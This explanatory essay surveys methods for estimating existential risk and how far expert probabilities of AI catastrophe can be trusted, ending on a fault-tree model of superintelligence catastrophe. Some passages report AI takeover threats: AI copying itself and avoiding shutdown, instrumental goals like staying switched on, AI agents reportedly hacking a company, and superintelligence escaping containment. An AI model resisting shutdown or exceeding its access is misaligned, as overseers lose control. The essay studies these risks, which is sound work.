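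No method did well on all four criteria. Bayesian networks, adapted scientific models and structured elicitation did best overall, but all three were hard to use. When the survey appeared, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. About 45% of the sources, including every source on the threat from AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

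Beard and colleagues also criticized how researchers used the methods. Several sources cite an unpublished 2006 working paper that can no longer be found online. Others repeat an estimate for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, argued that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk rested on a rigorous and suitable method. They compared several ways to improve the estimates. In one, an assessor judges how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two figures don't have to add up to 100%. For example, the assessor might decide that human adaptability gives 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to extinction, leaving 60% unassigned because this evidence doesn't settle the question. The assessor then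 combines the figures from different pieces of evidence.

Tonn and Stiefel wanted a panel of experts to see the results of every method before making an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues feared that this would blend approaches that are more useful separately. They also found that nobody had yet applied the more careful techniques for individual judgement well.

### Extrapolating from the past

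The simplest alternative to asking people is to count past events, which works reasonably well for volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Humans have never gone extinct, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses humanity's record of survival to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of.

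They assumed a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the risk of extinction had been about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been:

*e*^(−0.000069 × 200,000) = *e*^(−13.8) ≈ 1 in a million

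A rate that high is therefore almost impossible to believe. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If the count starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same reasoning gives a likely upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked these ceilings against other records. Typical mammal extinction rates fall well below them, as does the rate of mass extinctions. Very large volcanic eruptions seemed a possible exception, because one study estimates that they occur once every 17,000 years, but people survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

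The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A disease that would once have killed a single isolated group can now spread through air travel. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how vulnerable modern civilisation may be to old hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times.

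They also used the ceiling to argue that human activity is now the greater danger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If we assume that only one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest ceiling. If the 2022 forecasts of a 1% or 6% chance of extinction by 2100 are even roughly right, nearly all of that risk must come from human activity.

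For some hazards, the record contains only small events, so analysts estimate the chance of large ones by assuming how frequency falls as size increases. The pattern they choose can determine the estimate. Suppose that attacks killing more than 1,000 people happen once in ten years. If attacks ten times as deadly are always ten times as rare, one that kills more than a billion should happen about once in 10 million years. If deaths instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10,000, an attack that deadly should effectively never happen. Beard and colleagues note that researchers have used the first pattern for biological attacks and the second for influenza. One geophysicist concluded that the probability of an extreme solar storm was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely" after comparing his estimate with another scientist's.

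### What survivors can learn from surviving

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed that how long our species has lasted usually still counts as evidence about its risk of extinction, although the anthropic shadow seems to undermine any estimate based on our own survival. We know how long the species has lasted as well as that somebody is alive to ask the question.

In one model, human-like species can do science only after a chance development, such as language. If this takes a million years on average and each species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, nearly all of them die out first. The few that succeed typically do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists look back on a short history. Human scientists look back on at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if the extinction rate were that high. In this model, correcting for observer selection raises the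 upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

The correction fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years, every scientist would find a survival record at least that long, whatever the risk of extinction, so the record couldn't be used to estimate that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. With an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million, so for the correction to fail at that risk, an early start to science would have to be even less likely. They note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is decent evidence that the timing could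 vary, though it comes from only one species.

Even without observer selection, a short record can mislead. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. There is about a 67% chance that a century will pass without an impact, and a careless analyst would conclude from that record that the risk was close to zero. Counting the asteroids that passed nearby would give a better estimate.

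### The doomsday argument

Some philosophers and physicists have tried to estimate the risk without any evidence about particular hazards. In the doomsday argument, one imagines everybody who will ever live in order of birth and assumes that one is equally likely to be anywhere in the line. There is then a 95% chance of not being among the first 5%. If about 100 billion people came earlier, the total is at most, with 95% confidence:

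100 billion ÷ 0.05 = 2 trillion

At roughly 130 million births a year, the remaining 1.9 trillion people would all have been born in about 15,000 years.

A version that counts years gives a different answer. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned that there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of our species' history. If the species is 200,000 years old, that means a 2.5% chance that it has less than about 5,100 years left. Another version, published in 2016, gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. The estimates differ because the authors count different things and expect the risk to be spread differently over time.

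The argument assumes that people should treat themselves as random draws from all humans, including those not yet born, which is hard to justify. It also leaves out almost everything a person would want to know about the risk. Its result would be the same if nobody had ever built a nuclear weapon, as long as the number of births had not changed. Beard and colleagues rate it very low on every criterion except accessibility, but think it may help people choose a prior.

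### Multiplying along a chain

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have happened and multiplying their probabilities, as in the event tree for the backup generators. Each probability after the first is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

Researchers have used such a chain to estimate the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. For a pandemic to start, someone in the laboratory would have to become infected and biosecurity measures would then have to fail. According to Beard and colleagues, two teams applied this simple model to the same risk, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Seven orders of magnitude is the difference between one pandemic in a thousand years and one in ten billion years.

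A disagreement that large can build up over two steps if the teams differ by a factor of about 3,000 on each. They can do so by choosing different accident records or by disagreeing about how much safety has improved since those accidents. The multiplication is simple and easy to check, which can make the result look more objective than it is.

Some analysts give a range instead of a single figure. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite a study that estimated, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001% and 7%. They worry that officials will either take a figure from the middle or decide that so vague an estimate can be ignored. The second seems particularly unwise, since a danger that might be as high as 7% a year deserves more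 attention than one known to be tiny.

### Borrowing a scientific model

The highest-rated method starts with a detailed model that scientists built for another purpose. For example, astronomers can calculate where the asteroids they track are going, so they don't need to rely only on the average rate of past impacts. They have identified the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a resulting estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. This is probably the best-founded estimate in the field, and it fell because astronomers searched for these asteroids.

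Climate models are harder to adapt. Scientists generally design them to project the likely range of warming, so a catastrophe appears only among the extreme results, and researchers must then decide whether those results show a real risk or a fault in the model. A model can also miss a real danger if it leaves out the process that would cause it, and running it more times would not help. For example, one study found that very high levels of carbon dioxide might break up a common type of low cloud and add 8°C of warming, though the researchers stressed the uncertainty.

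Beard and colleagues advise small research groups to be cautious about adjusting such models themselves, because doing it well requires a thorough understanding of the model. The scientists who have that understanding often know less about existential risk.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

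*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The result is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

Allowing for a possible mistake in the report raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from one in a billion to about one in a million. Almost all of the new estimate comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a far better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

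A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers would still not be retracted, because a journal normally retracts a paper only when other scientists notice a serious problem.

To estimate the chance of a flaw in a particular case, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity. The model contains the positions and masses of the bodies that the analyst decided to include, and the calculations work out where they will go. The argument is sound only if the theory is adequate (*T*), the model is adequate given the theory (*M*), and the calculations are correct (*C*):

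*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M* | *T*) × *P*(*C*)

If the theory is 99.9% reliable and the other two are 99% reliable, there is about a 2% chance that something is wrong. Even arithmetic can be wrong. Hospital staff make errors in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The paper on natural extinction, which Ord co-wrote, gives the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as 1 in 200 million, but the correct figure is *e*^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. The error doesn't affect the argument, which needs only a very small number.

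When a report estimates a probability of one in a billion, doubt about its argument almost always raises the overall probability, because the estimate could be too low by far more than it could be too high. When the estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that it was too high.

Any argument might be wrong, but Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument makes a low risk estimate much more reassuring. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, this would bring the risk back down to about two in a billion. However, two arguments that rely on the same theory can both fail if that theory is wrong.

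The formula matters most for extremely small estimates. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth by producing a black hole or some other effect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is any realistic chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind it, a number that small adds almost nothing to the total. A separate argument is more reassuring, which is that cosmic rays have long been colliding at much higher energies without disaster, though even this record needs a correction for observer selection.

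Estimates for AI are usually far larger, so the formula affects them differently. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe but has a 50% chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1%, the total falls to 5.5%, and if it is 30%, the total rises to 20%. Doubt about the model is therefore a reason to widen the range, but not generally a reason to raise the estimate.

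### How bad, and how much work?

An estimate can be accurate and still not be an estimate of existential risk. The 1 in 120,000 figure is the chance of an asteroid impact, which people might well survive. In a reply to the survey, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, separated the two parts of the calculation:

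chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the event × chance that it is severe enough

If one in a hundred such impacts would end civilisation, the 1 in 120,000 becomes 1 in 12 million. Estimating the second factor requires a different kind of research, on how survivors would find food and keep order, and it can be more disputed than the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes one team of climate modellers who estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and so a less severe outcome. People who agree on the chance of war could therefore still disagree greatly about the chance of extinction.

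Baum also noticed that methods scoring well on rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness tended to score badly on accessibility, so better results generally take more work. Quick estimates are tempting, and their flaws are easy to overlook.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that this trade-off exists but argued that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original survey gives some idea of how. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and writing down one's assumptions and a range takes little extra effort. They suspected that researchers often avoid this to protect their reputations, since an expert who admits uncertainty may look less credible and one who shows their reasoning is easier to criticise.

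They also stressed that the purpose of an estimate matters. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change, for example, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year to decide how much weight to give to future generations. This compounds to nearly 10% over a century, a figure that can be mistaken for a finding, although the review had not investigated how likely extinction is. Rowe and Beard had earlier warned that such figures are easy to misuse. Someone calculating the benefit of a precaution needs a fairly accurate probability, while an official deciding which danger to tackle first may need to know only which is more likely.

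### What governments do

Official assessments tend to rank risks. A US law requires a report on global catastrophic risk that includes expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. RAND's 2024 assessment covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

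The 2025 edition of the British government's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of nearly ninety risks and places it in one of five bands for likelihood and one of five for impact. This works well for comparing floods with power cuts but badly for extinction. The highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a very bad industrial accident and the death of everyone in the country would both fall in it. The lowest band for likelihood covers anything below 0.2% over the period assessed, which is five years for most accidents and natural hazards. If spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.06% per five years, which would fall in the lowest band, and the experts' 6% is about 0.4%, which would fall in the next one up. The register deals mainly with sudden emergencies, and the government analyses the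 long-term risks of AI separately.

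## How far can expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe be trusted?

Nearly all published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are expert opinions, and several made the news in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

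Expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe are good evidence that many informed people are worried, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. People who have studied the question for weeks still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell whose are better.

### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to collect these probabilities is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the forecasts of 6% and 1% for extinction from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages in four months and explained their forecasts to one another. The institute couldn't reward anyone for being right about extinction, so it offered bonuses for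 persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures as evidence against relying on any of them.

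Months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since a forecast for 2100 would not be proved wrong soon enough to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

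The experts may also have been unrepresentative. Readers discussing *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote the full report as saying that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. Concern about AI is common in that movement. One reader adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were probably more interested in the subject than the average expert, and perhaps more worried.

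The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate tenfold.

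### Why the two sides disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. It chose 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

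The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

The concerned group's median estimate began at 25%, 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. After eight weeks the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

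In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that misunderstanding explained little of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also had similar expectations about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

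The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics were also more inclined to think that killing every human would remain difficult, that AI systems would rarely develop goals leading to extinction, and that society would respond adequately. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal to people planning their own lives.

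These differences came from general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

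The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

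A single question can't be expected to do much more, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate already allows for each possible answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%:

(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 25%

A surprising answer could still change minds a lot. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. This is closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023, but it doesn't show that an AI can survive attempts to shut it down.

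### Does short-term accuracy help?

In geopolitics, forecasters earn trust by being right repeatedly. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare how well the experts and superforecasters had predicted the near future. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

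The experts were further off on some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasts from both groups were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but still not clearly better than assuming that trends would continue.

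The institute also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a good record on these short-term questions is no reason to prefer one camp's estimate of extinction risk.

The superforecasters' errors on AI weaken one argument for a low estimate of the risk, that technology generally changes slowly. They don't show that the estimate is too low, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

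### Newer panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's 2026 median forecasts for a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the forecasts are 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. The 10% isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%, because it assumes rapid progress and concerns catastrophe rather than extinction.

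AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey, with answers collected in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, asked for the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

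The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so a slightly less worried sample would have had a lower median.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey took part, and those who didn't may have had different views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions in an earlier round and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Selection can also bias the results in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few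 researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it searched for names.

Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. This is an extreme case of selection, because people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are not typical, but experts who answer a long questionnaire about it may not be typical either.

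Wording affected the researchers' answers too. In the latest survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to justify a 56-year gap. Great caution is warranted when using such dates to plan a career or a pension.

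Someone can be an expert in AI without being an expert in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to learn them.

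### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". For AI, the reference classes people have proposed include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. We can learn little from these about whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

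Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. No such theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

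That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something as different as an AI catastrophe. They add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score.

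These totals are so high partly because each forecaster faces different events. If both forecast the same events, the first rule would need only about 100,000 forecasts, of which roughly 1,000 would concern events with a true chance below 1%. That is still far more than the 38 questions resolved so far. The argument is strongest for telling 1% from one in a million. It would take far fewer forecasts to identify someone who kept giving 10% to events that almost never happened, although a good record on such events might not carry over to AI.

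Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they think the technology will change the world, and in some circles a high estimate of doom signals commitment. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to avoid very low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low, but find them less persuasive and think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

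They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They do not object to forecasts of measurable progress in AI, and they accept that forecasts of existential risk may be useful to companies and other private decision makers, who don't have to justify their choices to the public. A person deciding how much to save doesn't have to either.

### Replies to the critics

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI development as well as arguments for it. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk needs as much support as a forecast does. The reader added that if nobody knows the risk, governments should also check that their policies would work well if it turned out to be high.

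Another reply is that a decision maker who declines to state a probability still acts as if they had assumed one. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. An official who calls the chance unknowable and rejects the precaution makes the same choice as one who is sure it is below 0.1%. Stating the number at least lets other people dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the official is applying a rule about the burden of proof. Such a rule may be sensible for a government, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and it is of little use to someone making a personal decision.

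These replies show that people can't avoid judging the probability, but the replies don't make any particular estimate reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who had to choose should prefer the superforecasters, because generalists had beaten specialists in earlier research. The institute's later check of this tournament gives little support for that preference, since the groups were equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

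The disagreement may not matter for some decisions. One of the sceptics in the follow-up wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. But the disagreement still matters to anyone who would decide differently at 1% than at 25%.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Part of the problem may be that a single percentage doesn't show how much the expert knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes supplementing such percentages with evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that separates evidence for a claim, evidence against it and ignorance. Tonn and Stiefel's assessor applied the same idea by leaving 60% unassigned.

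In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or about 17%. This is the Belief.
- Two sides can't produce a star, which leaves four that might. The Plausibility is therefore 4/6, or about 67%.
- If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3, or about 33%.

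Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

The concerned group's 25% could mean very different things:

| Certainty of catastrophe | Certainty of none | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
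|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the view [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe probably won't happen. One with the view [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. Hinton's comment that nobody knows how to estimate the risk suggests that his 10% estimate also reflects a lot of ignorance.

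The concerned and sceptical groups could agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn represents these three quantities, in that order, as a set of numbers and calls the first Belief. He shows that [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives a probability of 25% and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%, although Belief is 0.05% in both. But nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to a real difference in Belief as well.

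His formula for probability is also a choice. It ignores *I*, so the expert with almost no evidence gets 25% from the ratio of two tiny numbers. An analyst who split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get about 50%.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and neither admits any ignorance. Their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of one view by each part of the other:

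both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

they conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds to one. The Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. The Plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains. The result is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts as independent witnesses, each with strong evidence that no catastrophe will happen.

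Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The Belief is then 3% and the Plausibility 32%. This may be the better rule if the experts disagree because each has only part of the relevant information.

The result changes again if the experts have no evidence against catastrophe and the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance. Both rules then give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The same two starting figures can therefore lead to a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

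Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for AI because many of them have read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. If neither expert assigned any weight to ignorance, their combined figure under this method would be about 17%, roughly four times the result from Dempster's rule.

Lohn concedes that having several methods that give different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards all the conflict and assigns complete certainty to a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

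He also admits that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that officials should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. Experts might judge them less accurately than probabilities, which they have had more practice with. His main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, and he accepts that ordinary probability may be the best tool for this.

The less people know about a danger, the higher its Plausibility. Lohn notes that the high figures for AI might motivate stronger policies, but any danger that nobody has studied could score close to 100%. An official can't use Plausibility alone to decide which of several poorly understood dangers to tackle first.

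His practical advice doesn't depend on the choice of rule. He thinks officials should keep asking experts for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Anyone who reads that a researcher puts the risk at 10% can look for answers to the same two questions.

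## Has anyone modelled how advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe?

Since 2016, researchers have built several models of how advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The best known originally gave a probability of about 5% by 2070. These models set out each step, so critics can dispute a particular step rather than only the final percentage, but any probabilities they include are judgements. Most of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is less explicit, and Jackson and colleagues consider it difficult to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritise.

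### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in every respect. They considered only AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving its own hardware or software.

Two things must both happen. The superintelligence must gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it must then act unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions:

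- To gain the advantage, self-improvement of this kind must be possible, people must build an AI that can begin it, and attempts to contain the AI must fail.
- To act unsafely, the superintelligence must have unsafe goals because people failed to make them safe and it did not make them safe by itself, and nothing must deter it.

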